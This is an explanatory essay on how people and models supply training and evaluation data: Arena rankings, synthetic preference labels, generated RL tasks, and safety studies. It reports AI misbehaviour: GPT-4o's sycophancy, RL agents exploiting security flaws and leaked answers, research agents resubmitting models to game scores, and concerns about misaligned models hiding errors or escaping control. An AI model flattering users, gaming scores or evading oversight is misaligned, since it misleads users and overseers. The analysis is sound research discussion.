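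Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site by entering two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap probably too wide to be mostly chance. Arena considers it "a good thing" that testing helps a developer find its best model, which is fair if the version voters like best is also the most useful.

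Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that public preference votes always reflect product quality. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick came close to the top of Arena's ranking in April 2025, but Meta released a different version to the public. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves, and added the released version to the ranking. As of November 2026, that version is 260th, eight places below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

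The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data. Arena complained that the researchers put open models' share at only 8.8 per cent when the true figure was 40.9. The gap is largely a matter of definition, because the paper counts fully open-source models (8.9 per cent) separately from models that publish only their weights (29.7 per cent). Together they make up 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure.

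Arena conversations are useful training data. When Singh and colleagues raised their share of a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a model judged the test, so the result doesn't prove that human voters would have noticed an improvement.

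Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rules in force since April 2026, addresses some of these problems. A model that its developer tested privately now has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release, which removes most of the luck. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also lists the models it has retired. Developers may still test several versions privately, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests. Singh and colleagues asked for every score to be public and for a limit of perhaps three versions at a time, but the rules include neither.

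### An update that people liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and acknowledged that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

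Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because the automatic tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. It had no test for flattery. More user ratings would not have helped, because the existing ones were probably accurate in showing that people liked the answers when they read them. OpenAI needed someone to judge whether a pleasing answer was also good for the reader, and a few testers' concerns came closer to that judgment than thousands of user clicks did.

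OpenAI has since said it will let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the test results look good. It also said it will add tests for flattery and give more weight to testers' impressions. Arena has started to rank models on whether they take unauthorised actions or falsely claim to have finished a task, neither of which a voter can easily see in a short answer.

Developers depend on people more to judge product quality than they do for mathematics or software, since a reward model only predicts what people like and goes out of date as their standards rise. But they need to hire few people and don't have to wait long, because millions of people already use the products and a new model can collect thousands of votes within days. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery almost immediately. Learning how several months of flattery affect someone takes several months, however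 many users a product has, and that is closer to what safety researchers want to know.

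## Replacing human-made data with machine-made data

Models can now produce much of the training data that people used to make, but a developer that wants to know whether people like a product still has to ask them. Models can judge pairs of answers, build RL tasks with the software and graders they need, and set problems for themselves. This still draws on human work, though often on less of it, or on work that people did for other reasons.

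### Preference labels from a model

To replace a human rater, a developer shows a model a prompt with two answers, asks which is better, and trains on its choice as if a person had made it. Researchers tried GPT-3 as a cheap labeller in 2021, and Anthropic used a model's choices in 2022 to train a chatbot to be harmless. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled text better than crowdworkers did, and Lee and colleagues compared training on equal numbers of human and machine preference labels. But one human label costs as much as about a hundred machine labels, so a developer with a fixed budget isn't choosing between equal numbers. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at equal cost.

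To make the data, the researchers had a small model, a version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion weights, write both sides of a conversation. They gave it a randomly chosen persona each time to vary the subject, and a real conversation as a guide to length and format. The model wrote two answers to the final message. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the answers 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. Filters for length and repetition removed about half of what the small model wrote. For a second task, summarization, the small model invented a Reddit-style post and summarized it twice.

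This produced 105,128 pairs of answers for $1,068, about 1 cent a pair, and 109,639 pairs of summaries for $2,124, about 2 cents a pair. Writing the conversations cost $15.56 of the $1,068, and the 32 votes on each pair cost the rest. A developer who relied on a single vote could pay about a twentieth of a cent per pair of answers.

For human labels, Banerjee et al. assumed a price of $1.30 a pair, based on what Anthropic had paid crowdworkers for an earlier project. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons of answers or about 98,000 machine-made ones. The human comparisons came from existing collections:

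- HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared chatbot answers under written guidelines
- Anthropic's own comparisons of helpful and harmless answers
- SHP, which treats the higher-scoring of two Reddit comments as the better one
- OpenAI's TL;DR set, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts

Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights each: Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each model learned to imitate the preferred answers and then went through direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model. The penalty for each pair is still −ln p, where p comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, but an answer's score is now

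R = β × ln(p_new ÷ p_start).

The score measures how much more likely training has made the model to give that answer. Reducing the penalty therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, tested each trained model by comparing its answers to 2,048 prompts with reference answers from the human collections. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

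Machine-made pairs brought most of their helpfulness gains within the first few hundred dollars and added little after that. For Olmo 3, a budget of $1,000 lowered the win rate from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent. The human-made pairs, from HelpSteer3, hardly improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 pairs, they overtook the best machine-made result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. Banerjee and colleagues tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well before $13,000.

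Each human-made pair was more useful than a machine-made one. For two of the three models, 10,000 human-made pairs did better than any number of machine-made pairs up to about 98,000. Machine-made data did better at low budgets because it was cheap.

On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama reached a win rate of 72 per cent with machine-made pairs, but 59 per cent with $13,000 of human ones. Qwen could already summarize fairly well, and a little human data made it worse:

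| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Combining the two kinds of data didn't help either. When 95 to 99 per cent of a $13,000 budget went to human labels, the average result never beat the better of the two sources used alone. Human-made data can also be poor. Models trained on SHP ended up worse than untrained ones, probably because jokes and early comments score well on Reddit, as well as useful answers.

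The main weakness of the study is that a model chose the machine-made labels and another model graded the results. If the two share biases that people don't have, the test favours machine-made data. To check the grader, two of the researchers each judged 50 of its comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the grader agreed with them 72 and 76 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78 and 66 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of six or seven points. The check also doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes favour models trained on machine-made data.

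The grader's instructions for summaries put brevity and format ahead of content, which may also have tilted the result. Models trained on machine-made data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, against 213 for those trained on human data. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, since models trained on a mixture wrote the shortest summaries and still did worse.

The study is good evidence that machines can cheaply replace crowdworkers in judging everyday answers. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, whose better generators might raise the point at which machine-made data stops helping, and it doesn't cover specialist work. A comparison that took a lawyer half an hour at $150 an hour would cost as much as 7,000 machine labels, but no one has shown that those labels would be right about the law. People also supplied the test prompts and reference answers and checked the grader,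 work that doesn't grow with the number of training pairs.

### Tasks and environments built by models

An RL task is harder to generate than a label because the instruction, the software and the grader have to be consistent with each other. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how an agent can build all three given only a type of task, such as planning a trip. The agent collects information about hotels, restaurants and attractions from the web and stores it in a database. It writes functions for searching the database, then proposes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks solutions. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the solution or the checking program. It then makes the task harder in steps, adding new functions when the existing ones aren't enough.

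In the published example, a three-day trip from Hangzhou must not repeat a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and the afternoon's ticket less than 120. A planner has to search through many combinations to meet every condition, but a program can check a finished plan with a few comparisons. A model can therefore write tasks that it usually fails. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model that DeepSeek used to write them succeeded 12 per cent of the time on its first attempt, and GPT-5 62 per cent.

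DeepSeek kept only the invented tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. RL on these tasks alone raised scores on three tests of tool use that involved software absent from the model's training. RL on only coding and search did not improve scores on those tests.

Coding tasks need less invention because programmers have already done much of the work. DeepSeek took bug reports and their human-written fixes from public code and had an agent set up the software. It accepted a task if the recorded fix made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing that had worked before. This produced 24,667 tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu, reports more than 10,000 environments built in a similar way, in nine programming languages. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes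 CLI-Gym, a method that needs no bug reports because agents deliberately break working software so that a model can learn to repair it.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, lists 50,000 general tasks in invented environments, 11 times as many as DeepSeek had reported a month earlier. Xiaomi also trained on over 100,000 coding tasks and found that the gains carried over to mathematics and other kinds of agent work. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's result, but Xiaomi used different tests and about four times as many coding tasks.

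Some developers have a language model imitate software instead of building it. The Chinese developer Moonshot says on its product site, Kimi, that it trained its Kimi K2 model across hundreds of subject areas and thousands of tools, some real and some invented, with simulated users and a model as judge. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of models unrelated to Kimi K2, explains that a developer might prefer imitation because real online tools limit the number of requests and often fail. The imitation tools it describes read the documentation and the session history, then return a plausible result.

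A plausible result may still be wrong, just as it may be in a faulty copy of a sales program. *K2-Horizon* probably limits the harm by using these sessions as examples for the model to imitate rather than as a source of RL rewards. Such examples can be useful on their own. In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), a model trained only on simulated sessions scored 60 points on a test of customer-service work without any RL aimed at such tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model that also had RL, scored about 80.

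Adding more tasks helps less if they are badly designed. *Work Agents* (2026), another survey, reports a comparison in which the same model learned from 1,000 examples of office work. The model succeeded on 12.83 per cent of the tasks in a test called AutomationBench when each example involved a single service, and on 33.33 per cent when the examples came from environments that linked several services. The survey recommends that developers report how many tasks they tried to generate, how many they accepted and what the checking cost. Without those figures, readers can infer little from a large count of finished tasks about how much work the process saved.

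### A pipeline with agents at each step

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes furthest in replacing the people who build tasks. For coding, one agent decides whether a project can run and be checked automatically, chooses a starting point and designs the tests. Another sets up the software and removes traces of the solution. Several more agents attempt the task, and an inspecting agent reads their rollouts to look for errors, mismatches between instruction and tests, and opportunities for reward hacking. A repair agent fixes any faults and sends the task back for inspection. DeepSeek also trained the model to build better tasks by rewarding it for making them difficult and correct, but says this ability "remains far from perfect".

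DeepSeek kept its training method unchanged and attributes "essentially all" of the gains from post-training to better generated data and environments. The evidence for this is incomplete because DeepSeek increased the number of rollouts and the compute used for RL along with the number of tasks, and it doesn't report how much the model would have gained from training on the old tasks with the extra compute.

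People still contribute to this pipeline, but mostly through their ordinary work. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners use its latest model and can choose to send back their sessions. The pipeline turns sessions in which the model did badly into training tasks, with imitations of the tools involved. Nobody has to write instructions for these tasks because they come from work someone already needed done. Engineers also have to contain the agents, because during RL some exploited newly published security flaws or found answers leaking from a service that supplies software packages.

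According to the report, the model also lags behind much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The gap may be due more to the model's size than to its training data. Still, one would expect this pipeline to do worst on such tasks, because it starts from public code and the daily work of employees and partners, few of whom are likely to be practising biologists or chemists.

Zhipu paid for human work in such places. For *GLM-5*, it developed math and science problems with outside annotation vendors, including questions that require a model to use tools. It also had experts write answers for training, because a model trained only on model-written answers tended to write wordy, formulaic prose. In the coding and terminal work, by contrast, people mainly supplied starting examples and the criteria for accepting generated tasks.

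Web research seems easier to automate than science. *QUEST* (2026) trained research agents entirely on generated tasks, and its largest model had the best overall results among recent open-weight agents on eight tests. Such tasks take a lot of checking. Zhipu removed any search question that a model could answer without searching in at least one of eight attempts, then any that a simple search agent solved within a few steps. Another agent rejected questions with more than one valid answer or with conflicting evidence. These steps don't need an expert, but they work because the answers are short, already published facts.

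### Problems that a model sets for itself

In the methods described so far, a developer chooses the kinds of task and builds a pipeline around them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) leaves the choice of problems to the model being trained, which alternates between proposing problems and solving them. Every problem involves a short program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

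Suppose the model proposes a program that reverses a word and removes the vowels, with "bottle" as the input. A code interpreter runs the program, rejects it if it crashes, is unsafe or gives varying results, and otherwise records the output, "lttb". The model then tries to solve the problem. If it has to predict the output, a separate program compares its answer with "lttb". If it has to find an input that produces "lttb", the interpreter runs the proposed program on the model's word, so "battle" is as correct as "bottle".

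The interpreter matters because the model's own predictions are too unreliable to serve as the answer key. If the model wrongly predicted the output "ltb" and nothing checked it, training would reward the same mistake in later answers. The interpreter provides the actual output independently of the model, and it costs almost nothing to run.

R-Zero, another method from 2025, doesn't use that check. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions in ordinary language, and another, the solver, answers each several times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. R-Zero trains only on questions where between 30 and 80 per cent of the solver's answers agree, which are assumed to be neither too easy nor too hard.

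Agreement among a solver's answers is a poor test of whether a question makes sense. If a question leaves out a necessary number, the solver has to guess, and perhaps 40 per cent of its guesses coincide. R-Zero keeps that question but discards a sound one as too easy if 90 per cent of the answers agree. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that this filter raises the share of invalid questions. It also used GPT-5.6 Sol to check 200 questions from each of five training rounds, and the valid share fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth.

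To test whether bad questions harmed the solver, *Questioning the Questions* trained one copy of a small model on the original questions and another on repaired versions. The two did about equally well at first, but the copy trained on repaired questions finished with an average of 49.9 per cent on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.5 per cent for the other. Bad questions were therefore part of the reason that R-Zero stopped improving.

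Other researchers have tried to keep such loops reliable by adding outside input. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the challenger a few human-written problems and mixes human-written problems into the solver's training. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) has a much stronger model solve each rewritten problem three times and keeps the problem only if all three answers match. This should remove many confused questions, but it also removes valid ones that the stronger model can't answer consistently.

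Gains last longer in some experiments than in others. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models with 3 and 7 billion weights learned to search for answers to generated questions, and performed best after about 50 training steps. Later rounds added little or nothing. In *MM-Zero* (2026), models generated their own images and questions about them. One model's average on visual mathematics rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five. Neither result shows where a frontier model would stop improving, because five rounds is a short run and all these models are small, with much to gain.

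Having a model set its own problems comes closest to removing paid people from the production of tasks. People mainly contribute the text in the base model, the design of the training loop and the check on its output. But the method only works for tasks that the check can cover. An interpreter can determine what a program returns, but not whether a contract protects a client. DeepSeek's pipeline is a more practical version of the same idea, in which a model learns to build tasks that other agents then attempt and inspect. It still starts from work that people wanted done.

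### Less work for people, or different work

These methods greatly reduce the human work behind each label or task, but total demand for that work also depends on how many tasks developers want. As an invented example, suppose a developer used to buy 10,000 tasks that each took an expert five hours, or 50,000 hours in all. It now trains on a million tasks, of which 1 per cent need ten hours of expert time each. Average expert time per task falls from five hours to six minutes, but total expert time doubles to 100,000 hours.

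The market for specialists does not appear to have collapsed so far. According to 茄子, AI companies used to rely on mass labelling and now want data from fields such as law, medicine and complex programming. Mercor, which recruits such specialists, grew fast in 2026 while developers reported ever larger numbers of machine-generated tasks. One vendor's growth can't show what happened to the whole market, and a general rater who loses work can't easily retrain as a doctor. Results from Banerjee and colleagues suggest why general raters are easier to replace than specialists. On everyday answers, a cheap model agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other.

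Mercor is also replacing some human effort within its own business. Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on inference, which means running AI models, as on employee salaries. That sounds as if machines already cost a data vendor more than people do, but salaries exclude the contractors who make the data. In the first half of 2026, Mercor had roughly $200 million of its revenue left after paying its contractors about $410 million. If that money had to cover both inference and salaries, then at three to one, inference cost at most $150 million and salaries at most $50 million. The contractors would have earned about twice as much as the two combined. (Mercor may also have spent investors' money, in which case inference could have cost more.)

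Foody says the inference pays for itself by making Mercor's team better at their jobs. The inference may therefore be reducing the need for supervisors and reviewers more than the need for experts. Since good supervisors are hard to find, that could let Mercor use more experts.

Models may replace specialists too. Given a good reference answer, models already write medical rubrics that work about as well in training as those written by doctors. If a model can also write the reference answer, doctors would only need to check a sample and supply cases that models get wrong. 茄子 reports that Mercor considers human experts irreplaceable in complex, high-risk fields such as law. Mercor has an interest in saying so, but its claim has some support because those fields lack a cheap and reliable check.

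## Where safety research needs people

Most work in law and medicine has no easy and reliable check, and neither does some safety research. How much this matters depends on what people contribute. They label a model's answers as harmful or harmless, take part in experiments on how a model affects its users, decide what values it should follow, and judge whether research has made it safer.

### Labelling harmful answers

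Safety training began to rely less on human labellers as early as 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a way of training a chatbot to be harmless without asking people which of its answers are harmful. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English. The model answered a request meant to provoke a harmful response, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers, again using the principles, and its choices became preference data for RL.

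People still wrote the principles, a few worked examples of criticism and revision, and about 42,000 of the provoking requests, while a model wrote another 140,000. People also made the roughly 135,000 comparisons that taught the chatbot to be helpful, which were the capability part of the preference data. A model made the 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness, so the safety part no longer needed human raters in this project. Human labels for those comparisons would have cost about $240,000 at the $1.30 a pair that Banerjee and colleagues assumed.

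OpenAI went further in 2024 with deliberative alignment, a method for training models that reason before they answer, which needed no human-written example answers. OpenAI's staff wrote policies on what the model may and may not do. A model answered requests that included the relevant policy and wrote out how the policy applied, and a model judge with the same policy selected the good responses. OpenAI trained the model on these responses with the policy removed from the requests, so that it learned to recall the rules unprompted. A judge with access to the policy then scored the model's answers in RL.

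Developers still pay people for some of this work, as Anthropic's system card shows, but safety training may not need many labels. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 create safety training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, whereas Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat in 2023.

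The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The early version had already learned from some safety data, so the 65 per cent didn't come from the 2,400 examples alone. The audit used Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations that might bring out bad behaviour and another scores the responses, and a person might have scored some of them differently.

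A model can apply a rule only after somebody has thought of it. Human testers gave the first warning about GPT-4o's flattery. Developers still need people to notice new kinds of bad behaviour, write the rules and check samples of the model's labels. This work takes far fewer hours than labelling every pair.

### Experiments on people

Some dangers depend on what a person does with a model's answer, so measuring them requires observing people. Biology is the clearest case. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. But a beginner with good advice may still fail at the laboratory work.

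Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to work through low-risk versions of the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them.

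*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task. The core sequence of tasks is growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
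| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, and so did five of the 76 without. The models may still have helped, because the group with them got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

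The trial was too small for its main question because far fewer people succeeded than expected. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where 8.57 allows for a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Hong and colleagues had assumed rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, for which the formula gives 72, close to the 75 they planned for. If the true rate without models is 6.6 per cent, detecting even a doubling takes about 350 people in each group, or 700 in all.

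Money is not the main obstacle to a larger trial. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million, which is about $12,400 per participant, or $84 for each of the roughly 22,600 hours participants spent in the laboratory. Foundation model makers paid Mercor more than $1.9 million on an average day in the first half of 2026. A trial with 700 participants would cost just under $9 million at the same cost per person, and probably less because most of the costs are fixed.

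METR considers staff the greater difficulty, especially people who can organise such a trial. Four people worked on this one for over a year. The post's author may have an interest in saying so, having helped to run the trial and wanting Active Site to find good recruits, but Barber and Denain heard a similar complaint about supervisors at data vendors. A vendor can use an experienced supervisor on thousands of similar tasks, whereas a trial of a different danger needs new tasks, participants and ethical approval. METR expects it to be much harder still to study whether models help teams of experts.

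The results also arrive late. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, and by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The problem is worse in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomized trial evaluated a model released 21 months before publication. The median for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, was three months.

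METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and using them to validate the cheaper written tests that developers can repeat for every model. This works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

The trial needed human participants, even though much of its measurement was automatic. Instruments counted living cells and measured the quantity and purity of DNA, and a commercial service sequenced it. A model would be no substitute for the participants, because it would have to reproduce a beginner's misunderstandings and could not make physical mistakes such as contaminating a dish. Experiments at a computer are no substitute for laboratory work either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found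 that models helped novices substantially on eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Anyone relying on that result alone might have expected a larger effect in the laboratory than the trial found. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows laboratory technique better than text describes it.

Developers can reuse a task over many rollouts, but researchers can't reuse participants, who are no longer beginners after 156 hours in a laboratory. Some findings can still be reused. METR notes that experts used to disagree about how well novices would do unaided, and later trials can now start from a measured rate.

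Experiments are much quicker when people can take part online. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

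The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversations, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters tried again after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, so its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

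If the first experiment's median of 14 minutes was typical, all the conversations took about 4,400 hours, a fifth of the time spent in the biology trial. At the £12 an hour that ordinary online workers earned as persuaders, the participants' time would cost about £53,000. The debaters' research, conversations, bonuses and prizes in the first experiment add roughly £32,000. Neither figure includes the researchers' own time, which probably cost more. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old when the study appeared. Later studies can compare new models with the debaters' existing results, though they will still need new people to persuade.

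The nearest counterpart in capability work is user feedback, which costs a developer almost nothing once a product is in use. Safety researchers can't wait for ordinary use to show whether an unfiltered model helps someone make a virus. Before they get any results, they have to find volunteers, replace anything dangerous with something harmless and get approval from an ethics board.

### Deciding what values a model should follow

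Constitutional AI leaves open who should write the constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting rules. A developer could try to skip the poll by having a model predict the votes. Reward models already predict which answers people will like, and a strong enough model might predict their moral opinions almost perfectly.

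Even a correct prediction of people's answers might not settle how the model should behave, because their first answer may not be one they would stand by. Users liked GPT-4o's flattery, so following a perfect prediction of their ratings would have meant flattering them. A developer could instead ask the model to predict what people would say after careful reflection, but then someone has to decide what counts as careful reflection, and nobody can observe the result to check the prediction.

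Developers may also need people's consent to the rules for AI models, as well as information about their views, and better prediction can't supply that consent. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because predicting the patient's agreement doesn't give the surgeon permission. Voters who lose an election may accept the result because they took part, and they could reasonably object if the government had skipped the vote because it knew the outcome. Someone who cares only about outcomes might reply that asking people is worthwhile only when it leads to better rules or makes people more willing to accept them.

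A model can also make its own predictions come true. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. If a model advises millions of people and predicts their values, its predictions may be accurate partly because it has changed their minds. Comparing the predictions with people's later answers wouldn't reveal this.

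### Judging whether the research worked

Alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make models pursue what people intend, needs someone to judge its results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith asks whether AI could do this research as well as top human experts. Automating it is difficult because alignment research is harder to check than capability research. A developer has to recognise good research to train a model as a researcher, and also has to recognise bad research before relying on the model's results.

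In capability work, a test score or the speed of a program often shows whether the work succeeded. Alignment researchers want to know how a model would behave in situations that nobody can safely create, such as one in which it could permanently escape human control. Experiments on current models give only indirect evidence about this, and the more conceptual work rests on arguments that experts dispute. If a model does the research, it might also be misaligned and have reasons to hide its mistakes. Carlsmith still thinks there is a good chance of automating alignment research successfully. Experiments give clearer feedback than conceptual work, so developers could automate experiments first and use what they learn to get better at checking conceptual work.

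A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that developers can ultimately measure capability by revenue, but only fallible human judgement can assess alignment. Developers can also recover from failed capability work and try again, but may not be able to after an alignment failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how such a failure could happen without sabotage by the AIs doing the research. Their work could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other models notice, leaving the developer confident in an unsafe model.

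The main experiment by Chen and colleagues covers the part of this research that is easier to measure. They chose ten well-known failures with public tests, including deception, flattery and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, and use it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. It then received the scores but never saw the test questions. It was also not allowed to use answers written by a stronger model.

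On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 60 to 80 per cent has therefore achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. The geometric mean of n shares is the nth root of their product. With shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is only 0.43, and a single test with no improvement brings it to zero. This discouraged agents from training for one test and neglecting the others.

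The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents hadn't known about. The gains largely persisted in Petri's invented conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours, paid at $150 an hour, and the team then tested the ideas as written. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost around $130, at about $4 an hour each, excluding GPU costs. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

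The conditions favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents learned from about 150 scored methods per failure. The best of 150 noisy results also owes more to luck than the best of four or five. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and resources, might also have done better. Even so, the agents needed no human guidance on how to fix a failure once they could measure it.

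People did provide the tests that the agents used to score 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each test before accepting it. With four to six tests per failure, they inspected between 2,000 and 3,000 items, which would take perhaps 70 to 100 hours at two minutes each. Other researchers had already spent much longer creating the tests.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive long RL on other tasks. If a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it, agents have no way to measure their progress in fixing it. Some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, which would make each experiment on them slow. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capability,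 "where feedback is easier to obtain".

The safeguards were imperfect as well. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reports, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The study also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but this check could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. People need to decide whether greater honesty is worth that loss.

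In some capability research tasks, the score is much closer to the goal. *The Research Loop*, a summary of Anthropic's work, describes one that the company sets for every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Faster code saves computing time whether or not anyone understands why it is faster. If the checks miss an error, engineers will probably find it when the code trains a bad model. A better honesty score, however, is useful only if the model is also honest when nobody is testing it, and users may not be able to tell whether it is.

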